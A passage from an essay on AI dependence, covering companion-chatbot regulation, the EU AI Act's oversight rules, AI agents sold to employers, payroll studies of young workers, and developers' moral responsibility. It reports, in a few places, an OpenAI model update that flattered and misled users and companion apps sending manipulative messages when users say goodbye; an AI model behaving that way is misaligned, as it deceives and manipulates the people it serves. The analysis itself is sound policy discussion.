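Companies already analyse these conversations, as OpenAI's estimate shows, so banning detection would be difficult, and people in danger would go without help. Regulators can require companies to do as much as possible without reading messages. For example, a company needs to know only the length of a session to send a two-hour reminder.

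### The objection that lonely people will lose support

Many people use AI companions because they have few alternatives. Just Security reports that China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and that more than half of them don't live with their children. It also cites research in which short conversations with chatbots eased loneliness, especially among isolated older adults.

As written, China's Measures protect these users fairly well. Adults can keep their companions, and companies are not allowed to try to replace the rest of their social life. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), expects the rules to move companies away from pursuing "high user stickiness" and towards healthier products. That would be good for lonely people, but first the largest companies dropped their companions and kept their assistants. A regulator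 could reduce the damage by stating clearly which companion features are allowed for adults and by requiring several months' notice before a company removes them.

Young people could lose useful tools too. The Business Council of New York State argued that S9051B would "effectively ban minors from accessing" increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. This seems overstated, because the law prohibits features, not chatbots themselves. But a company with few young users may find it cheaper to exclude them than to build a separate version, as the Chinese companies found it cheaper to remove characters.

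In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) objects to time limits, age checks for everyone and the idea of online "addiction" in general. Ambrose would rather give parents better controls and let them mark a device as a child's, so that apps don't have to collect proof of age from adults. This would protect privacy better than checking everyone's age, but it would do little for a child whose parents never set it up, or for a lonely adult.

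The criticism of time limits has some merit. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, heavy users were doing worse, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot was the cause. Little evidence supports choosing either two hours or three. A reminder is a small enough imposition to justify on weak evidence, but a hard limit needs a better reason, at least for adults.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

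The EU's AI Act has few rules specifically about AI companions. Since 2 August 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*), providers have had to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. The Act also prohibits some harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Ordinary companion apps don't automatically count as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties, though Geopolitechs notes that the European Commission could add them later.

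For high-risk systems, the Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which the companion laws don't cover. These systems include AI that screens job applicants, helps decide whom to dismiss, grades exams or forms part of certain medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

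Under Article 14, the developer builds in the oversight measures it can and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, a developer might provide a hospital with a screen that displays the evidence for a diagnosis, and require the hospital to give its doctors time to read it. This is close to what Passi and Singh ask for, and it places duties on the company that controls the design.

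Awareness may not be enough. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis at the end of a night shift. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch, so a developer could supply a warning, a training manual and a stop button without showing that they work. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would be a better test of whether overseers catch them.

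These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. That gives employers another 16 months, and hospitals another year, to reorganise their work around AI before the duties apply.

### What the laws leave out

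Most of the dependence described in the earlier sections falls outside all these laws. China excludes work assistants and education from its Measures unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, so a student who copies every answer from a chatbot, as many did in the Turkish experiment, would get no warning about dependence. New York's new law will cover the chatbot if the student is a minor, but it restricts features such as flattery and pretended relationships, not correct answers to maths problems.

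Coding agents such as Claude Code aren't companions, and using one for ordinary programming doesn't make it high-risk in the EU. None of the rules above would therefore stop Anthropic from changing the default from asking first to acting. China has separate rules for agents, which Zhao discusses alongside the Measures in *China's new AI rules*. Zhao worries mainly about agents' security problems, such as stolen passwords and leaked company data.

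There are reasons to regulate only emotional dependence. Losing an AI companion may cause immediate distress, whereas a programmer who forgets how a database works may never suffer for it. Businesses can also judge their own interests better than a lonely 14-year-old can. But the bookkeeper from the first section was dependent without feeling anything for the software, and the colleague who lost a job had no choice about it.

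Some lawmakers are separately addressing the use of AI in the workplace. California's SB 947 would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It would regulate how employers make these decisions and would not regulate AI developers. A manager could still personally decide to replace a whole call centre with an AI agent.

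## Selling AI agents to employers

Employers can now buy an AI agent directly from its developer to take over part of their work, and the developer can supply engineers to install it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents for particular jobs and connect them to the customer's records. They also help redesign the customer's procedures, which brings them closer to decisions about staff than they would be if they only sold software.

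### What the two companies offer

OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside large firms, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026), the platform links agents to a firm's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal apps. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much as a new employee has a login. State Farm, Uber and HP were among the first customers.

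In July OpenAI added Presence, a narrower product for phone calls and chat. According to *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (2026), each deployment starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims. The customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Presence also answers OpenAI's English-language support line, where it resolves 75% of issues without a person. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an issue counts as resolved if the caller gives up.

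Anthropic also sells Claude to whole departments, and its website has separate offers for customer support, cybersecurity, legal and sales teams. *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools* (Forlini, 2026) describes a feature added in November that lets Claude join a video call and start on the work while people are still talking. Claude can also connect to more than 9,000 apps, including Salesforce and Workday, and act inside them.

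In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a business that sends engineers to work inside customers' organisations. The OpenAI Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion and was buying a consultancy with about 150 specialists, according to *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second purchase brought the number of engineers into the hundreds. The engineers choose a few procedures with the customer's managers and staff, then rebuild them around OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a similar firm for mid-sized businesses such as community banks, founded with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) puts the firm's committed capital at about $1.5 billion.

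Many of the investors own potential customers. OpenAI's partners together back more than 2,000 businesses. If the engineers cut an insurer's costs, an investment firm with a stake in both the insurer and the Deployment Company gains from the fee and from the insurer's higher profit.

OpenAI agrees the price of Presence separately for each deployment, so outsiders can't easily compare it with the wages it might save. Anthropic charges for its business subscriptions partly by the number of users. It charges for its programming interface (API), which lets firms connect Claude to their own software, by how much text the model processes. These ways of charging create different incentives, because a supplier that charges per user earns less when a customer cuts staff, while one that charges by use earns more when agents take over more of the work.

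### Assistants or replacements

Neither company tells employers outright that they can dismiss people. OpenAI's current sales page for Frontier offers both agents that help staff and agents that run a process from start to finish, and the rest of the marketing is similarly mixed.

| Offer | The company's words | How it presents staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, at launch | "hire AI coworkers who take on many of the tasks people already do" | Agents do work that people do now |
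| Frontier's "AI teammates" | "support individual roles and teams" | People get help |
| Frontier for business processes | "run end-to-end workflows" | Agents do the process, at lower cost |
| Presence | resolves issues "without human assistance" | People handle what is left |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | "empowering people and teams to do more" | People get help |
| Anthropic's services firm | "allowing clinicians to devote more time to patient care" | People get help |

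The friendlier and blunter wordings can describe the same change. In Anthropic's example, engineers build tools for a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours to documentation, medical coding and insurers' approval forms. The clinicians would presumably welcome the help. But a practice that employs a medical coder might decide it no longer needs one, in which case the tool would have replaced the coder as well as assisting the clinicians.

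The term "coworker" is just as ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026), the software company Asana describes its agents as teammates with defined roles. Such a teammate may spare existing staff from working late, or a manager may use it instead of filling a vacancy. The marketing is therefore better evidence of what developers think employers want to hear than of how agents affect staff.

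### How Anthropic counts automation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, people hand Claude a task with little or no further input. They might give a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", or only send back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. In augmentation, people work through a task with Claude, ask it to explain something, or have it check their work.

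Anthropic reported that 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, were augmentation and 45% were automation. In the previous report, automation led slightly, 49% to 47%. Businesses automate far more. Anthropic's September 2025 report classified 77% of API use as automation, and Anthropic (2026) describes API use as mostly business use.

A program that sends Claude ten thousand invoices overnight through the API counts as automation almost by definition, because nobody is there to reply. A firm whose accountants discuss those invoices with Claude all day would probably use the app, which the API figure doesn't cover. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that businesses are more eager to replace people.

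In 2026 Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their sessions from mid-May to early June. The people who automated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chance of finding a new job over the next year, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. They were also more likely to think AI had raised the market value of their skills, and they reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else.

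Enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic found much the same result after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is an imperfect measure of enthusiasm. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, 23% were managers, and only 12% were women. Respondents also assessed their own learning, which people can misjudge. The Turkish students who copied answers from GPT-4 thought they had learned as much as their classmates.

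The respondents were much more pessimistic about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Only 10% thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Both views could be right, because a senior programmer who hands over routine work may become more valuable when the firm no longer needs a beginner to do it.

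### What the automation share can't show about jobs

Suppose that ten employees at an insurer each settle 20 claims a day, and a chatbot augments their work so that each can settle 30. If the insurer still receives 200 claims a day, it needs only seven of the employees. If faster service attracts enough customers to raise the number of claims to 300, it needs all ten. The Economic Index would record the same conversations in both cases.

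Automation doesn't necessarily eliminate a job. A charity that uses Claude to translate its leaflets into eight more languages may never have had the money for a translator. Researchers have to look at payrolls to find out how automation affected employment.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known payroll study is Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later with data up to June 2026. Its main sample follows the same firms throughout and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compares employment across groups and ages.

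The sample showed no sign of mass job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

People aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. The 13% that newspapers quoted in 2025 came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

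Firms mostly stopped hiring young people rather than laying them off. The loss is hard to see because layoff counts don't include someone who never got a first job as a programmer.

The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the automation and augmentation shares from Anthropic's Economic Index together with overall use. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Among people over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with a higher augmentation share.

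This is the closest the data come to testing whether the way people use AI affects jobs, but nobody assigned occupations to one kind of use or the other. People tend to automate work that consists of short, predictable tasks, and firms might have cut entry-level hiring in such work for other reasons. Even if AI caused the decline, the nature of the work may have mattered more than the design of any chatbot.

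In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates don't explain the drop in entry-level hiring well. Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Before any adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the gap fell to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and could have been due to chance. A weak job market for graduates could explain this, but AI might also hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what colleges teach.

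*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, adds that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss and has continued to grow since they first reported it.

### Studies that find little effect

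Other researchers looked for effects on workers in general and found almost none. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the results ruled out an average change of more than 1%. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology.

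Anthropic's own economists reached a similar conclusion. City AM reports that they described the effect as subtle and expected firms' use of AI to lag behind its capabilities for years. However, they found a 14% slowdown in hiring among people aged 22 to 25, which *The Entry Point Is Closing* calls modest.

These results fit the Stanford study better than the headlines suggest, since it also finds no general loss of jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so they could do badly in the job market for a few years without noticeably changing the average. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when employers had chatbots but hardly any agents, so they cannot rule out larger effects from the products on sale now.

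Employers blame AI for job cuts more often than they used to. According to Live in the Future, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,714 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. That is fewer than 18,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count also relies on employers' explanations, and employers have a reason to cite AI, since adopting it sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

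### Call centres

Call centres are where agents seem most likely to be replacing people, because both developers are selling hard there. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall started in rich countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who left call centre work moved to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

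However, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in May that overseas call centre employment was still growing. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

The two sets of figures may measure different things. The Philippine number includes firms that do accounting, data processing and other office work for foreign clients, so it could rise while phone work shrinks. The Philippines might also gain from AI for a while if American companies close their own call centres, use AI agents for easy calls and send the difficult ones to Manila. The association also has a reason to present growth, because it wants clients to keep sending work.

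A decline of 5.3% in nearly three years is small for an occupation that many people expected to disappear. It is also a poor measure of what Presence can do, because OpenAI released the product only three months before Revelio published its figures.

### Hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic develops AI agents and, as an employer, uses them heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents its employees were directing worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. Meanwhile, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

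The number of juniors may have grown even as their share fell, because the company tripled in size. If its technical teams tripled too, 21 juniors among 100 people would have become 42 among 300. Anthropic also became famous and rich during the same period, which makes it easier to recruit experienced people. Managers' own accounts are therefore better evidence of AI's effect on hiring than the shares are. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study by 华尔街见闻, reports that about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

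Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) recounts that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, which came out when the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company that sells agents benefits from claims that agents can transform a business. But the fall in junior hiring is hardly flattering, and it matches what the Stanford researchers found elsewhere.

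Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In practice, they read only part of the output and build tools to monitor the agents. This comes close to dependence, because Anthropic can no longer check all of the work without giving up much of the time the agents save.

### How a firm comes to depend on one supplier

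Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. For example, an electricity company that employs 200 people to answer billing calls might buy an AI agent, keep 30 of those employees and save $6 million a year after paying the supplier. Two years later, the supplier might raise its price by $2 million.

Going back to people would cost the company $6 million a year more than the old arrangement, plus the expense of hiring and training 170 of them. So it will pay the extra $2 million a year unless it can find another AI supplier. If switching to a rival at the old price had a one-time cost of $3 million, the company would recover the money in 18 months, and the threat of leaving might persuade the first supplier to withdraw the price increase. Competition can therefore protect the company from its supplier even though the company can no longer realistically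 do without AI.

The cost of switching suppliers depends partly on product design. Over time, an agent accumulates instructions, permissions, test cases and a record of how the firm handles exceptions. OpenAI advertises this as "durable institutional memory". This memory makes the agent better at its job, but switching becomes expensive if a competitor's agent can't read it. The supplier's engineers may also be the only people who understand how the rebuilt procedures fit together.

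OpenAI says that Frontier uses open standards, works with a customer's existing systems and can run agents from other companies. On its sales page, it also promises methods that the customer's own team can take over. Customers will find it much easier to switch if they can also take the agent's memory with them, and they would be wise to get that in writing before dismissing any employees.

Technical standards cannot bring back former employees or the knowledge they never wrote down, such as which meters in an old housing estate give false readings. A firm could keep a few experienced people on the phones full time and have others take calls for a week every few months. This would reduce the annual savings, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to call it waste.

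There is little evidence that firms have become trapped in this way, and most of these products are less than a year old. But a developer can withdraw a model that some customers badly want to keep, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o.

### Firms that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that resumed hiring people for work it had given to AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

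Klarna only partly reversed course. It kept the assistant, which it said later that year was doing the work of more than 800 people. Klarna could also change course fairly easily because it had bought most of its customer service from outsourcing firms, which can supply more people at short notice. A company that had dismissed its own specialists would have found this harder.

In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot had made 45 call centre roles unnecessary. The staff's union disputed this and said that calls were increasing. That August the bank admitted its mistake, apologised and let the employees stay. In both cases the employer made the original decision, and in Australia a union did more to change it than anything in the product.

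### Predictions of job losses

Leaders of AI companies have predicted much greater job losses than the data support so far. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. That July Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of jobs, such as customer support, would disappear entirely.

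In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company now hires more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Claude can run the experiments that a senior researcher once needed a team for. Clark expects hiring in the rest of the economy to change in the same way.

These leaders know more than most people about their upcoming models. They also have products to sell, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Predicting that AI will replace half of all junior staff is fairly good advertising to employers, even though it is bad publicity among workers.

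Amodei's prediction runs until 2030, so it's too early to call it wrong. It could also be self-fulfilling. *The Entry Point Is Closing* suggests that employers may believe it strongly enough to stop hiring juniors now, before agents can do the whole job. A firm that did so would run short of experienced staff in the 2030s if the agents still needed supervision.

### What developers propose to do about it

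Anthropic has started an early-warning system for its own workforce and a scheme for moving employees to other roles, but it concedes in its report that these measures can't solve the wider shortage of entry-level jobs, according to 华尔街见闻. Anthropic also suggests in the report that technology employers give workers shares in the company, according to Bot Mutiny. Shares would compensate employees whose work is changing, but they wouldn't help young people who don't get hired, who account for most of the damage in the Stanford data.

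Amodei has suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3%, with the government redistributing the money. Companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would pay $3 billion a year. Divided among the roughly 170 million people in the US labour force, that is about $18 each. To give people much more than that, the government would have to limit payments to those who had lost work, or AI revenue would have to grow enormously.

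The companies have also spent some of their own money. In 2025 Anthropic began funding research on how AI affects the economy and what governments could do about it, and OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Training makes sense for people whose jobs now involve agents, but it helps less if firms want fewer beginners, because it doesn't create job openings.

Altman and OpenAI also helped fund one of the largest American trials of a basic income. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and spent more on food, rent and helping relatives. This suggests that payments of that size don't make most people give up work. But jobs were plentiful during the trial, and Altman and Amodei expect that to change.

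### How much product design decides

Usage data support Feng and colleagues' argument that an agent's autonomy depends on design as well as capability. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Anthropic rated Claude Code sessions 0.37 points higher than conversations in its chat and office apps. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kind of task in Claude Code. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the apps but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models.

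Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That may well be true of how much people delegate, although someone who wants to hand over a whole task will pick a product built for that. The conclusion doesn't extend to whether people keep their jobs, because these users were all still employed.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is more directly relevant to employment. It followed 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among beginners, and new workers became less likely to quit. So a product designed to assist can make inexperienced customer support workers more useful to an employer, whereas Presence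 is meant to do that work alone.

Even so, the company could have used the gain to cut staff. If each person resolves 15% more issues, the company needs about 13% fewer people to handle the same number of issues. A developer can't prevent such cuts by building an assistant that keeps a person in every conversation.

Model capability also matters. One interviewee said that Claude had changed, almost overnight, the kind of people Anthropic's performance engineering team needed. A better model can have that effect even if the interface and sales pitch stay the same. The models of 2022 could not have replaced a billing department, however the product was designed.

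Employers' decisions explain why the same product has such different effects at different firms. ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026) reports that 98% of OpenAI's employees used its agent Codex, compared with 17% of subscribers at other organisations. Each buyer of Presence also sets its own rule for when a caller reaches a person. One bank might transfer anyone who asks, while another might make callers argue with the agent first.

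Product design alone doesn't determine which jobs AI agents take, because that also depends on what the agents can do and whether employers give them the work. Design has more influence over what remains for people to do. For example, it can affect whether a junior employee drafts the reply to an unusual complaint with the agent's help or never sees the complaint.

This division is less clear when the developers' engineers help a customer choose which procedures to rebuild, a decision employers used to make alone. The engineers could propose a version that keeps beginners working on real cases, and estimate its cost. The customer could still refuse, but its managers would have to compare the two versions before they stopped hiring.

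## Whether control over design makes developers responsible

The case for holding a developer morally responsible for dependence on its product has four premises:

1. The developer chose the design.
2. It could have foreseen the effect.
3. It had a workable alternative.
4. It profited.

The argument doesn't require that anyone meant harm.

### Testing the premises

Anthropic's new default for Claude Code clearly meets the first premise, because the company picked both the setting and the date. It is harder to say what a company chose when a model acquires a behaviour in training. Nobody at OpenAI wrote flattery into the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but the company chose to release that version when it could have kept the old one. At Character.AI, users wrote many of the characters. The company had more control over how long a 15-year-old could keep talking to a character than over what the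 character said in a particular conversation.

The GPT-4o update is the best test of foresight. Staff had complained that the new version flattered people, so OpenAI could have expected it to mislead some users, though probably not that some would end up in hospital. Moral and legal judgements usually require foresight of the general kind of harm, not its details. The case for foresight is much weaker for Claude Code, because its long-term effect on programmers' ability to supervise agents is still unknown. Anthropic can hardly be blamed for an effect that nobody has established. But it is in the best position to study that effect, and ignorance would be a poor excuse later if it never did.

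Character.AI had an obvious alternative, capping teenagers' chats, but didn't adopt it until late 2025. An alternative can also stop being available, as OpenAI's had by the time it retired GPT-4o.

Character.AI does not meet the fourth premise, since it was losing money, but it would be odd if that excused the company. A restaurant that poisons its customers is no less to blame if it is unprofitable. The argument for blame does not depend on profit, though profit can explain why a company ignored a warning, and people who gain from a risk have less reason to complain if they have to pay for the harm.

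### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts who should deal with each of 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts scored only the risks they knew about, and 127 considered themselves qualified to judge the loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions to AI.

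The same team later published average scores for several kinds of company. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores with the risks that the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge.

| Risk | Responsibility of general-purpose developers (out of 5) | Responsibility of deployers | General-purpose developers that acknowledge it | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
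|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2 of 13 | 4 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3 of 13 | 6 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1 of 13 | 3 |
| Discrimination | 4.6 | 4.3 | 11 of 13 | 41 |

The gap between developers and deployers is too small to mean much. Experts rated specialised developers' responsibility for loss of human agency at 3.9, and that of the companies that supply computing power and data at 2.8. Across most of the 24 risks, they typically gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a 4 or 5, about the same as developers. They considered users moderately responsible at most.

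Some experts disagreed strongly. One held users primarily responsible for losing their own agency and wanted to teach them to think critically before they delegate. Another raised developers to the top score because they set the objectives and constraints everyone else must work with. On fraud, a third expert rated governments only minimally responsible, arguing that blaming them for AI risks is like "saying that judges are responsible for crimes being committed". In this expert's view, a government's job is to hold the responsible company to account.

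The scores don't establish that the experts blame developers. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single score covering all three. A high score could therefore reflect a developer's duty or ability to address a risk it didn't cause. The experts were also judging who should address a risk in future, whereas blame concerns past actions. Nine of them worked at frontier AI companies, so the panel mostly expresses an outside view. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large user of AI, paid for both studies. According to the researchers, it reviewed the designs but had no influence on the results.

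### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 companies, including the 100 largest by market value. They counted any statement that recognised a risk, even if the company described no response to it. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered them most responsible for than other risks.

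The four companies that acknowledged the loss of human agency were all in the information sector. IBM warned that AI agents "could affect the individuals' ability to engage in critical thinking", which is close to the concern about dependence. Salesforce gave a much narrower example, that an agent might send emails a sales manager hadn't reviewed.

What a company writes about a risk may not match what it does about it. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely connected a measure to a particular risk, so readers can't tell what, if anything, most of them do about lost agency. The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded at the time. Both have published research on how people come to rely on their chatbots, so the low count may make the industry look less aware of the problem than it is.

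The researchers want companies to report on a common set of risks, plus others that suit their sector and their role in AI. They cite a study of climate reporting in which British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after disclosure became compulsory. Emissions are much easier to measure than lost agency, so disclosure might have a smaller effect on AI companies.

### Users and employers make their own choices

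Some OpenAI employees argued in 2020 that adults should be free to befriend a chatbot. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had given this kind of argument a precise form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, people normally trace the outcome to that person and not to whoever gave them the opportunity. For example, they attribute a stabbing to the attacker, not to the shop that sold the knife.

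The reply succeeds for an adult who wants an AI partner and understands what that involves. It fails when any of these conditions is missing. A 14-year-old can't weigh the choice as an adult can, and someone in the middle of a psychotic episode isn't choosing freely in the ordinary sense. Others lack the facts, as the Turkish students did when they misjudged their own learning. A developer can also design a product to interfere with the choice itself, for example by having an AI companion hint at one more secret when a user who has decided to leave says goodbye.

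Employers meet Hart and Honoré's conditions much more easily than developers do, because an employer knows its own staff and can test the agent before deciding whether to buy it. One expert in the Delphi study wrote that makers of solar cells aren't responsible for lost coal-mining jobs, and that call centre operators, not chatbot makers, should look after call centre workers.

The law can already hold companies to what their AI tells customers. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. A tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline had to honour it. The case concerned the airline's duty to its customer, so it doesn't settle what duties a chatbot's developer might have.

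A developer bears more responsibility when its engineers help decide which procedures to automate. But people usually blame an accomplice only if the main act was wrong, and dismissing staff because a machine can do the work is generally lawful and can be reasonable. A developer that helps an employer cut jobs therefore shares in a decision that isn't necessarily blameworthy.

### A rival would do the same

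Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others. The same reasoning applies to companion products, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose its most attached users to a worse chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy paper by an advocacy group that supports regulation, concedes that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

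The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because what a person does himself matters, not only the total harm.

Someone who cares only about total effects can still object that rivals don't all make the same design choices. De Freitas and colleagues found that five companion apps used manipulative messages when users said goodbye and a sixth did not. In the HumanAgencyBench tests, Anthropic's models left major decisions to the user more than three times as often as xAI's did.

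The reply also exposes a gap in the first section's test for causal responsibility, which is whether a different choice would have made the outcome less likely. Suppose two people set fire to a house at the same moment, and either fire would have destroyed it. The test would count neither person as responsible, because the house would have burned down anyway, even though both of them burned it down. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. By that standard, a developer can't escape causal responsibility by pointing to a rival who was ready to do the same.

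Competition affects how much anyone can reasonably ask of developers. A company that gave up companion products might achieve nothing and go out of business, whereas one that lets users leave when they say goodbye loses about a minute of their time. An expert in the Delphi study suggested that developers could reduce competitive pressure by forming a mutual insurance company, which they would own together and use to set minimum standards and police one another.

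### No single company causes a society-wide outcome

When many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns of the same problem in AI, where "responsibility shared across many actors becomes responsibility held by none".

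Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known answer. In his example, a thousand torturers each turn their own victim's dial a thousand times, until the pain is severe. They then switch to a system in which each presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone makes no noticeable difference.

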